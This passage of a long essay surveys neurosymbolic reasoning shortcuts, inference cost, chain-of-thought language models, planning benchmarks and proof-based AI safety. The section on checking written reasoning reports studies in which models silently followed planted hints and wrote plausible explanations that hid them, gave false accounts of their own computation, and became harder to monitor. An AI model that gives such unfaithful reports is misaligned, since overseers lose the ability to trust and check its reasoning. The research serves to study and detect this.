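In reconstruction, a second network has to redraw each picture from its symbol. It can't do this if a 4 and a 2 share a symbol, but it still can if symbols are swapped. The next three rows add other tasks that use the same digits. Learning sums and products together leaves more than the intended grounding here, contrary to what Marconato and colleagues write, because reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 changes neither the sum nor the product. The same is true of 3 and 2. Developers can easily overestimate how many groundings a second task rules out, so it is worth counting those that remain.

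Their overview also records how the remedies did in published experiments. In the table below, "yes" means that a remedy prevented every shortcut.

| Remedy | Main cost | Digit arithmetic | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the symbols | People label what is in each picture | Yes | No |
| A few model examples of each symbol | A small number of labels | Yes | No |
| Several tasks at once | Correct answers for every task | Yes | Not tested |
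| Reconstruction | A second network to train | Yes | Not tested |
| Pressure to use all symbols evenly | Very little | Not tested | No |

In the column for driving, no remedy that researchers tested prevented all the shortcuts, not even the expensive one of labelling the symbols themselves. A remedy's success with digits is therefore weak evidence that it will work for driving.

Streets are harder partly because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of symbols and still get the others wrong, and 20 yes-or-no facts have 1,048,576 combinations. Reconstruction requires the symbols to correspond to separate visible features. This works for a digit on a plain background, but a network can't redraw a whole street from the words "pedestrian" and "red light". Developers could get cheap labels from a large model trained on captioned pictures, which has probably had to learn to tell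 a person from a traffic light. But these models still misidentify some basic visual concepts, and their mistakes would enter the training labels.

Developers can sometimes change the rules instead. For example, they might add a rule that a red light and a green light are never on together. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights would then break this rule whenever a pedestrian stood in front of a green light, if the data include such pictures. The network could still report red lights as pedestrians, but this would only make the ambulance too cautious. Developers can't change the rules of addition in this way, because any extra rule would make it a different operation.

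If developers can't remove a shortcut, they can at least try to find out which symbols it affects. Ordinary neurosymbolic systems tend to be very confident even about symbols they have grounded wrongly. A method called *bears* instead trains five to ten networks on the same task and encourages them to ground their symbols differently. One network might label pedestrians as red lights and another might label red lights as pedestrians, but they will all label green lights the same way if the task leaves no doubt about them. The average of their outputs is then uncertain about exactly the symbols that the task leaves open. In experiments, this worked better than other ways of estimating uncertainty.

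This kind of awareness shows people which symbols not to trust and where a few labels would help most, though it leaves the shortcut in place. Researchers needed fewer labels when they asked for them only where *bears* was uncertain. This seems to be the most practical remedy for a task like driving, because it doesn't require removing every shortcut in advance. However, agreement among the networks doesn't prove that the grounding is right, since they may all have learned the same wrong one.

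### The cost of considering every combination

Exact reasoning is expensive because the network's output is uncertain, and the system has to consider every combination of symbols that it might stand for. One picture of a digit has ten possible readings, two pictures have 100, and *n* pictures have 10ⁿ. The probability of an answer *y* for an input *x* is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*c* | *x*),

where the sum covers every combination *c* that leads to *y* according to the rules. With ten pictures there are ten billion combinations to check, and training repeats the calculation for every example.

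For the sum of ten digits, a program can avoid almost all of this work by calculating how likely each running total is after one picture, then after two, and so on. Ten digits can't add up to more than 90, so the calculation takes about 4,000 multiplications.

Knowledge compilation, the method behind DeepProbLog's diagrams, finds such savings automatically. It produces a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses intermediate results, so the time for each example is proportional to the circuit's size. In the worst case, however, that size grows exponentially with the length of the rules, and the program may run out of time or memory before answering any questions.

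No known method avoids the problem for every set of rules, because exact inference is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"). Solving a #P problem means counting how many solutions there are, rather than only deciding whether one exists, as in NP problems such as 3-SAT. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P.

Counting the solutions to a set of rules can be hard even when finding one is trivial. Take the rules "A or B" and "B or C". Making all three facts true satisfies both rules. In total, five of the eight combinations do. Four have B true, with any values of A and C, and one has B false, with A and C both true. If A, B and C are each true with probability 0.5, the rules hold with probability 5/8, so anyone who can calculate the probability can also count the solutions. With hundreds of facts and rules of this simple form, no known method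 for counting the solutions is always fast.

The search for shortcuts faces the same difficulty, because counting the groundings that fit also means counting solutions. A tool called *countrss* estimates this number before training, but it relies on approximate counting and assumes that the network processes each object separately.

Approximation also helps with inference. A program can sample combinations at random and count how many lead to the answer. With 10,000 samples, an estimate of a probability near 0.62 will typically be off by about 0.005, however many combinations there are. Sampling works badly when the network gives the correct answer a very low probability. If that probability is one in a million, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 samples will lead to the answer, in which case the network will learn nothing from that example. Better methods look for combinations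 that explain the answer, then correct the estimate for having favoured them.

Other methods calculate a lower and an upper limit for the probability and gradually bring them closer together. In the earlier example with two digits, the combination of 3 and 5 had a probability of 0.56 and gave a sum of 8, while 3 and 0 had a probability of 0.24 and did not. After examining only these two combinations, a program can place the probability of 8 between 0.56 and 0.76. If the question is only whether 8 is more likely than not, the program can stop there, because the lower limit is above 0.5 and the answer is already certain.

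Marra and colleagues point out that training and use have different requirements. A rough estimate is often good enough for adjusting weights, because later examples can correct the errors. A guarantee about a particular action may need an exact result or a proven limit, and the system has to produce it every time it acts. Saving computation by approximating during training therefore doesn't reduce the computation needed for the guarantee.

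### Objections about differentiability, independence and scale

The workshop paper also answers three common objections, which it calls misconceptions. One is that the logical part must be differentiable, meaning a small change in its input produces a small, calculable change in its output. Neural networks learn from such changes, but the output of a logical rule jumps from true to false.

The reply is that only the network has to be differentiable. In the digit example, a logical program can calculate that 3 and 5 account for 90 per cent of the probability of a sum of 8, and the training procedure can use that figure as a target for the network, however the program calculated it. Abductive learning also uses the rules to generate labels. If the correct sum is 8 and the network reads 3 and 4, the program looks for the smallest correction, such as changing the 4 to a 5. The network is then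 trained on the corrected labels as if a person had supplied them. This answers the objection well, but the correction may be wrong, since changing the 3 to a 4 would also give 8.

Another objection is that neurosymbolic systems have to treat their symbols as independent of one another. Many do so to speed up calculation, but this prevents most of them from representing their own ambiguity. Suppose a system is given two pictures, each a 0 or a 1, and has to say whether they differ. If it reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, its answers will still always be right. Given a 1 and a 0, a system that represented this ambiguity would assign a probability of 0.5 to "1, 0" and 0.5 to "0, 1". A system that treats the digits as independent can only give each picture a 0.5 probability of being a 1. It then assigns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to "1, 1" and the same to "0, 0", both of which lead to the wrong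 answer that the pictures are the same.

Marra and colleagues reply that the designer chooses whether to assume independence. In DeepProbLog, for instance, a programmer could make both digits depend on a single hidden coin toss that decides between "1, 0" and "0, 1". They are right that the field isn't committed to independence. But designers adopted the assumption to save computation, so dropping it to deal with shortcuts can require even more computation. A newer method, NeSyDM, is meant to avoid this by filling in the symbols over several steps. It assumes independence only within each step, so it can reuse the faster calculations.

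The last objection is that neurosymbolic systems, and the circuits that many of them use, can't scale to large problems. The paper concedes that exact inference can remain hard but argues that this doesn't limit the whole field. Its best example is protein design, which one of its authors has worked on. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. The system avoids summing over all of them during training by learning to predict each amino acid from the others, which takes only 20 scores at each of the 100 positions. A separate program searches for complete sequences when designing a protein. The method can train on proteins in which several thousand amino acids interact.

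This shows that a neurosymbolic system can scale by replacing exact inference during training with an approximation that suits the problem. But it gives little reason to expect an equally good approximation for a household robot.

### Who writes the rules

Arithmetic and traffic law already have explicit rules. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for tidying a house or answering a company's email, and the history of Cyc shows how much work it takes to write one. Marra and colleagues warn that wrong or overly strict rules can make a system worse, so designers have to decide what to encode and how strictly to enforce it. A rule against moving any object the robot can't identify would protect the vase, but it might prevent the robot from clearing most tables.

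A system could learn the rules from data along with the symbols, but this gives it new ways to reach correct answers for the wrong reasons. A network might report a pedestrian when the road is empty and an empty road when there is a pedestrian, and the system might learn the rule "go if there is a pedestrian", so that the two mistakes cancel out. Marconato and colleagues call such cases joint reasoning shortcuts and report that they can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Labelling the symbols helps less here, because a system can learn the right symbols and still combine them by the wrong rules.

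Language models could write the rules instead, as Sinha and colleagues hope. In 2025 Stein and colleagues found a related failure when they asked language models to invent both the symbols and a program for a task. The models sometimes produced poorly grounded symbols that still led to accurate answers. A person who reviewed only the program might miss the problem, because each rule would make sense if its words had their ordinary meanings. To catch it, the reviewer would also have to compare the symbols with the pictures they describe, which is the labelling work that developers had hoped to avoid.

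## Language models that reason in written steps (2022 to 2026)

Developers of language models got a great deal of step-by-step reasoning without writing the kind of rules that neurosymbolic researchers write for their systems. They first prompted the models to write out their reasoning, and later rewarded any reasoning that led to correct answers.

### Written text as working memory

A language model produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. If it has to answer at once, all the work must fit into a single pass, but if it first writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the text and the next pass can start from it. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. The steps hold one result while the model works out the next, roughly as working memory does in Evans and Stanovich's account of deliberate thinking.

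Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much writing out the steps helps. (This is not the Sinha who compared neurosymbolic frameworks.) They gave models a list pairing common words with whole numbers, then named some of the words and asked for the running total. Suppose "apple" is 40, "chair" is −15, "river" is 22 and "stone" is 9. A model that writes 40, 25, 47, 56 needs only one lookup and one addition at a time, while a model that has to write 56 straight away must do all the lookups and additions without writing down any intermediate totals. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, failed at even four such steps without a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason in writing, managed over 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 managed over 2,100.

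The method became popular in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked solutions in front of each question. This raised the score of PaLM, Google's largest model at the time, from 18 to 57 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. Later that year Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave no worked solutions and only added the words "Let's think step by step", which raised another model's score on the same problems from 10 to 41 per cent. Models trained mainly to predict text evidently already had some ability to reason in steps.

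### Training on answers that a program can check

OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, learned to produce much longer chains through reinforcement learning. OpenAI kept most of the details secret, but DeepSeek published its method for R1 in January 2025. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score of attempt *i* is then

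*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one of four attempts is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes each token in the right attempt slightly more likely and each token in the wrong attempts slightly less likely. If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. An early version was trained this way without any human examples of reasoning, and its success rate on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

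The program checks only the final answer, so an attempt with a false step still earns the full reward if the answer is right.

Some researchers doubt that this training adds any new reasoning. A model that solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, so training might only make it produce its best attempt first. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, letting both write the same total amount of text. On one older set of mathematics problems, the ordinary versions did about as well as the reasoning models when one correct answer in many attempts counted as success. They did worse on the 2024 AIME, and the gap was wider on the 2025 AIME.

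This could mean that reasoning training helps most on hard problems. But people found the 2025 contest easier than the 2024 one, so the models may instead have seen some of the 2024 problems before. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded that contest mathematics couldn't show which explanation was right, and they used puzzles instead.

### Small steps on a shared blackboard

In a side note about reflexes, Case suggested why writing things down should help so much. The note describes a mental blackboard that many small reflexes can read and write on. One reflex responds to "4 + 7" by writing "11". Another responds to a two-digit number in the middle of an addition by carrying its first digit. Together they can add large numbers, which none of them can do alone. Versions of the idea go back to 1959, and Case thought it resembled chain of thought, in which a model uses its own output as the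 blackboard. Case added that if logic is only intuition plus a blackboard, uniting logic and intuition may be easier than it looks.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built something very close to this. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In their system, a separate call to a language model makes each move. Each call receives only the information needed for that step and outputs a move and the new position, which goes to the next call.

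A model that is right 99 per cent of the time would be expected to slip after about 100 moves. The system therefore repeats each call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

| Lead required, *k* | Wrong moves, with *p* = 0.99 | Chance of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake |
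|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically none |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically none |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The system completed the puzzle without an error and didn't need reasoning models. This is good evidence that many quick judgements and a shared record can add up to a very long piece of exact work. It is weaker evidence about logic in general, because the designers decided beforehand what counted as a step, and in the Tower of Hanoi a simple rule gives each next move. The experiment didn't test whether the system could work out the next step in an unfamiliar problem. Voting also fails wherever the model's most likely answer is wrong.

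Written steps also preserve mistakes. If every step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a model has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps without an error, which is 69 steps at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. A gain that looks negligible on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long. But Sinha and colleagues found that ordinary models did worse than the formula predicts, because their accuracy fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier text, accuracy at the hundredth turn fell further. Larger models were no less prone to this, but earlier errors hardly affected recent reasoning models.

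### Planning puzzles and the argument over Apple's results

Planners like STRIPS choose which steps to take, and *PlanBench* (2022) gave language models the same kind of problem. In its main puzzle, Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 failed most of the tests. A variant called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the logic but changes the words. For example, "pick up" becomes "attack". The change doesn't affect a symbolic planner, because it never used the meaning of the words.

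*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that an early version of o1 solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 per cent of those with misleading words and 37.3 per cent of those with random strings. Earlier models had solved at most a few per cent of the problems disguised in either way. So o1 relied heavily on familiar words, but it must also have used something else to solve a third of the problems without them. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the planner Fast Downward solved all 600 disguised problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1 took well over a minute. All these problems had at most five blocks, and o1's success rate dropped quickly on larger ones.

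Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models and ordinary ones on increasingly large versions of four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld, a checker-jumping puzzle, and River Crossing, a relative of McCarthy's missionaries and cannibals in which actors and their agents share a boat. The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on the smallest puzzles and clearly better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, about eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi, both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help.

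The paper appeared in June 2025, and newspapers reported it as a warning about the whole approach. Within days Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely by the language model Claude Opus. Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so the Apple team had marked models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

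The objection about River Crossing was right, and the Apple team dropped the larger cases. They replied that models had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The objection about length is less convincing. Lawsen estimated about ten tokens per move, so the 255 moves for eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. They typically went wrong at around the fortieth move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested models with up to eight disks, and none ran out of tokens there either.

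In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both disputed tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves solve the puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without finishing.

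Sinha and colleagues' explanation seems the most plausible to me. On their reading, the models have the right plan, since they start out following it, but fail to carry it out. That would also explain why giving them the algorithm didn't help, because they already had it. The Apple team could fairly answer that carrying out steps reliably is part of reasoning, and that a planner like STRIPS doesn't make such mistakes. But a person reciting 255 moves might also slip, and that wouldn't show that the person can't plan.

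### Frontier models against classical planners

By 2026, results from newer models had made most of this evidence out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with newer models) tested language models on 360 new problems of eight kinds from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some involved as many as 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. The models worked without tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Each problem also had a disguised version, with all names replaced by random strings.

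| | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight kinds of problem even in disguise. It identified Sokoban, for instance, from the grid and the things to push. Recognising a problem might have let it recall a known method, but that can't account for its success, because disguising the problems led it to solve seven fewer among the four kinds it recognised and also seven fewer among the four it didn't.

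I would expect the disguise to lower the performance even of a system that combines Case's two abilities, though researchers usually count any such loss against the models. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than random ones, and nobody takes this as evidence that they can't calculate. Knowledge of what a table is gives a planner an advantage over one that has only a string of letters to work with. STRIPS lacked this kind of knowledge when it ignored the vase.

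The comparison favors the models in some ways. Each planner had half an hour on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB to run. The test accepted any valid plan, and planners remain far ahead at finding the shortest one. The models' results also varied widely by type of problem. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, against 31 for the best planner, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, against 34. Models' plans also need checking, because models lack the planners' guarantee that every plan is valid.

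### The position in late 2026

Planning problems come with a full list of actions and their effects, but ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of the games, while the best frontier model at the time of release scored about 0.5 per cent. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent.

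In September the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each used a different harness, the software that feeds the model its observations and passes on its actions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and which the foundation uses for comparisons. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the text that the model works from. Much of the gap came from better management of this text, the "blackboard" in Case's side note. The foundation does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent.

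Longer practical tasks show a similar trend. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

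In a note added in December 2025, Case wrote that opinion seemed to be turning against the idea that language models could scale up to general intelligence. Case cited Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who had come to regard language models as a dead end, and the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who had written about how poorly they scale. If the note is read as a forecast that progress would soon stop, the results above had contradicted it by the following summer. The narrower doubt about scaling is harder to judge, because developers changed the training, the length of the reasoning and the harness along with the size of the models, and a benchmark score doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

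### Training, tools, or no general union yet

Researchers who accept these results still disagree about whether they unite logic and intuition, and if so how.

On one view, training united the two abilities. Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The LessWrong commenter who criticised Case's argument in 2024 expected the same to be true of reasoning. Gemini's planning results fit this view well, since nobody gave it a planning procedure and it used no tools. Sutton himself, however, objects that language models learn mainly by imitating people instead of from experience. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers partly addresses that objection.

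Gary Marcus drew the opposite conclusion in 2025, arguing that the gains reasoning models made by writing and running code vindicated neurosymbolic AI. Chiatti and colleagues also count tool use as neurosymbolic. They describe ReAct, a method in which a model reasons in words, takes an action such as a database query or a calculation, reads the result and reasons again. The tool supplies exact steps, but the model still decides which tool to use and how to interpret the output. Both decisions are often brittle, and an early wrong choice can make every later step wrong.

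Marra and colleagues add that solvers and proof checkers also help to train frontier models. This broadens the neurosymbolic view considerably. If a program that marks answers counts as the symbolic part, then DeepSeek-R1 is a hybrid too, although nothing symbolic runs when it answers a question. Under this definition, the two views describe the same system and differ mainly in terminology.

Language models differ in how much outside help they need while solving a problem. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a method in which a language model translates a problem into a formal planning language and an ordinary planner solves it. On four sets of PlanBench problems, the method raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 77 to 92 per cent and substantially helped the much larger GPT-5.4. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97 per cent with or without the method.

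This comparison could be extended by testing each model, with and without code or a planner, on increasingly long problems of new kinds whose solution methods appear in no training text. If training is enough, the advantage from using the tools should shrink with each generation of models, even on the longest problems. If explicit logic is indispensable, the advantage should persist and grow with problem length. Existing results are mixed, and saturated tests such as PlanBench can't settle the question, because a model that already scores 97 per cent without tools has almost no room to improve with them.

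Reasoning models learned from problems with checkable answers, and the planning problems and ARC-AGI-3 both have clear criteria for success. Sceptics who see no general union of logic and intuition yet would therefore test the models on work that no program can mark, such as advising on a family dispute or judging a company's strategy. If experts assessing that work after the event find that training on mathematics and code has improved the models' judgement too, the union is general. If the improvement is limited to tasks that programs can check, developers have extended AlphaZero's kind of success to many more closed worlds.

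On the evidence so far, Case's third claim no longer holds for the abilities themselves. Single systems now recognise pictures, understand ordinary language and carry out long plans, and they came about much as the commenter expected. Tools still seem better for long exact calculations, if only because they need far less computation. I think the sceptics' question is still open.

### Whether the written steps can be checked

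A person can read the steps in a chain of thought, but this doesn't fully resolve Case's worry about verification. The reasoning can be invalid, and even a valid argument can differ from how the model actually reached its answer.

Addition makes the last difference clear. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the inside of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The explanation is readable and every step is valid. It is also false as a report, since the network had done something else. (The model gave it after the answer, so it was not a chain of thought, but nothing about writing the steps first makes them true.)

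A careful reader, or a proof checker if the argument is formal, can judge whether a model's written argument is valid, but not whether it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. To test that, researchers have to change something that should affect the answer and see whether the written reasoning mentions it.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues nudged GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model toward particular answers to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the influence. In one version, each question followed worked examples with the options ordered so that the right answer was always A. In another, the prompt included a remark suggesting a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points as the models switched to the suggested answer and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such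 answers, and only one mentioned the influence.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or an answer hidden in the question's data. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had almost certainly used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

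These rates come from situations designed to provoke this behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens in normal use. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first, and looked for models that consistently gave the same answer to both, with a different argument each time. They found this in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small ordinary model, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. But the test detects only reasoning that contradicts itself, so a model with a consistent hidden reason would pass.

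METR offered a partly reassuring explanation in August 2025. A hint that gives the answer away takes no work to use, so a model can use it without writing anything down. METR repeated the experiment with hints that models could use only by working through a complicated calculation, and the models nearly always showed the calculation in their reasoning. On this account, a chain of thought is most trustworthy when the model needs to write out the steps to reach its answer, and least trustworthy about quick judgements, which is also where Case located the trouble with intuition.

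Better networks may need to write down fewer steps, though. The network that worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting did both steps without writing them down. The reward that produced reasoning models doesn't discourage this, because it depends on the answer and not on whether the written steps led to it. In December 2025 OpenAI found that models which reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not made models much harder to monitor. In September 2026 it reported reduced monitorability, meaning that a model's written reasoning had become a less reliable way to detect what it was doing.

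For some tasks, people can ignore the reasoning and check the result. Corrêa and colleagues didn't need to know how Gemini had found a plan, because their checking program tested the plan against the listed actions and the goal. But this is the same guarantee that STRIPS offered, so the program would also accept a plan to clear the table by tipping it over.

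## Attempts to prove learned systems safe (2023 to 2026)

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tried to base AI safety on checking a system's outputs instead of its reasoning. A learned system, however opaque, would propose an action, and a small program that people understand would allow it only if given a proof that the action is safe. People would have to trust the checking program, the description of the world and the definition of "safe", but not the learned system.

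### Proof as a condition for acting

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the boldest proposal in *Provably safe systems*, which was to let an untrusted AI system search for proofs and have a simple program check them. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro is the computer scientist who argued that survival helps achieve most goals. Finding a proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but a program that checks proofs in the language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python. The AI system doesn't need to be trusted because even a superintelligent one can't prove a falsehood.

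Their basic component is proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a proof that it will meet a specification when run. Machines would not act without such a proof. Terrorists who wanted to release an engineered virus would need a design program, computer chips, a DNA synthesis machine and drones, each of which would require a proof of safety that the terrorists could not supply.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to discover useful methods, but ordinary code to run them. Another program would extract the method from the trained network and rewrite it as that code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy case in which an automated tool turned a network's method of addition into Python, and his team proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. This is much harder to do for language models. Claude's method of adding 36 and 59 is already messier than the toy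 network's, and nobody has a specification to prove for most of what a language model does.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (2023) argues that proof is the only path to safety. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough adversary may find it. A missing proof does imply a possible violation if the formal description is complete, but the adversary may have almost no chance of finding it. For example, nobody can prove that a burglar will never guess a random 128-bit key, because one of the possible guesses is correct. Yet a burglar who made a billion guesses a second for a billion years would have a chance of success below one in ten trillion. A proven limit on the probability of failure would therefore often be enough.

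### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) allowed for such limits. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Bengio, and Szegedy, whose team discovered adversarial examples. A system counts as "guaranteed safe" if three components together produce a quantitative guarantee of its safety. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper ranks the options for each component by how much safety each option would give if it worked.

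| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Opaque learned simulator | Judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human theories | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for a limited property | Randomised tests |
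| 4 | Proved to agree with the laws of physics | Logic, with networks recognising some concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Written by AI in parts that people audit | Search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
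| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Proven limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof that people can read |

Only the top three levels of verifier give what they call strong guarantees.

Suppose a neural network controls a pump that gives a patient a painkiller every hour. The specification is that the patient's body must never contain more than 100 mg of the drug. The world model says that the body clears between 10 and 30 per cent of it each hour. A small gatekeeper program keeps a number *U*, which is the most that the body could contain. It allows a dose *d* only if

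*U* + *d* ≤ 100,

and otherwise reduces the dose until it fits. An hour later it replaces *U* with 0.9 × (*U* + *d*).

| Hour | *U* before the dose | Network proposes | Gatekeeper allows | *U* an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 mg | 60 mg | 60 mg | 54 mg |
| 1 | 54 mg | 60 mg | 46 mg | 90 mg |
| 2 | 90 mg | 30 mg | 10 mg | 90 mg |

The proof is short. If the true amount is no more than *U* before a dose, it is no more than *U* + *d* afterwards, which is at most 100 mg. At least 10 per cent of that has gone an hour later, so the amount is no more than the new *U*. The same reasoning applies to every later hour, whatever the network proposes.

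| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| If the four statements below are true, the amount never exceeds 100 mg | Proved |
| This patient clears at least 10 per cent an hour | Assumed |
| The pump delivers exactly the dose the gatekeeper allows | Assumed |
| The patient starts with none of the drug and gets none elsewhere | Assumed |
| The gatekeeper program runs as written | Assumed here, though a separate proof could cover its code |

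The specification also assumes that 100 mg is a safe amount for this patient. If the patient's kidneys are failing and clear only 5 per cent of the drug an hour, the first dose leaves 57 mg, and the second brings the total to 103 mg. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a patient who clears the drug faster.

The proof also does not show that the treatment works. If a patient clears 30 per cent of the drug an hour, steady hourly doses of 10 mg bring the amount in the body to about 33 mg just after each dose, which may not relieve the pain. A pump that never gave any drug would meet the specification. This is a drawback of a cautious model, and somebody has to specify effectiveness separately.

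Dalrymple and colleagues let users account for doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 97.6 per cent for a day but 49 per cent for 30 days. Doctors would have to estimate ε from trials and patients' records, because its value cannot be proved. A monitor could also compare blood tests with the model's predictions and switch to a simple backup if the two differ.

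A system must be able to satisfy their specifications completely. This removes one danger in the delivery robot's goal, because a pump that has kept the amount below 100 mg gains nothing by lowering it further. But the paper's examples vary greatly in difficulty. For translating a program between computer languages, the specification is roughly that both programs do the same thing. For a household robot, it includes that no harm comes to humans, which nobody has a formula for.

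### Bengio's Scientist AI

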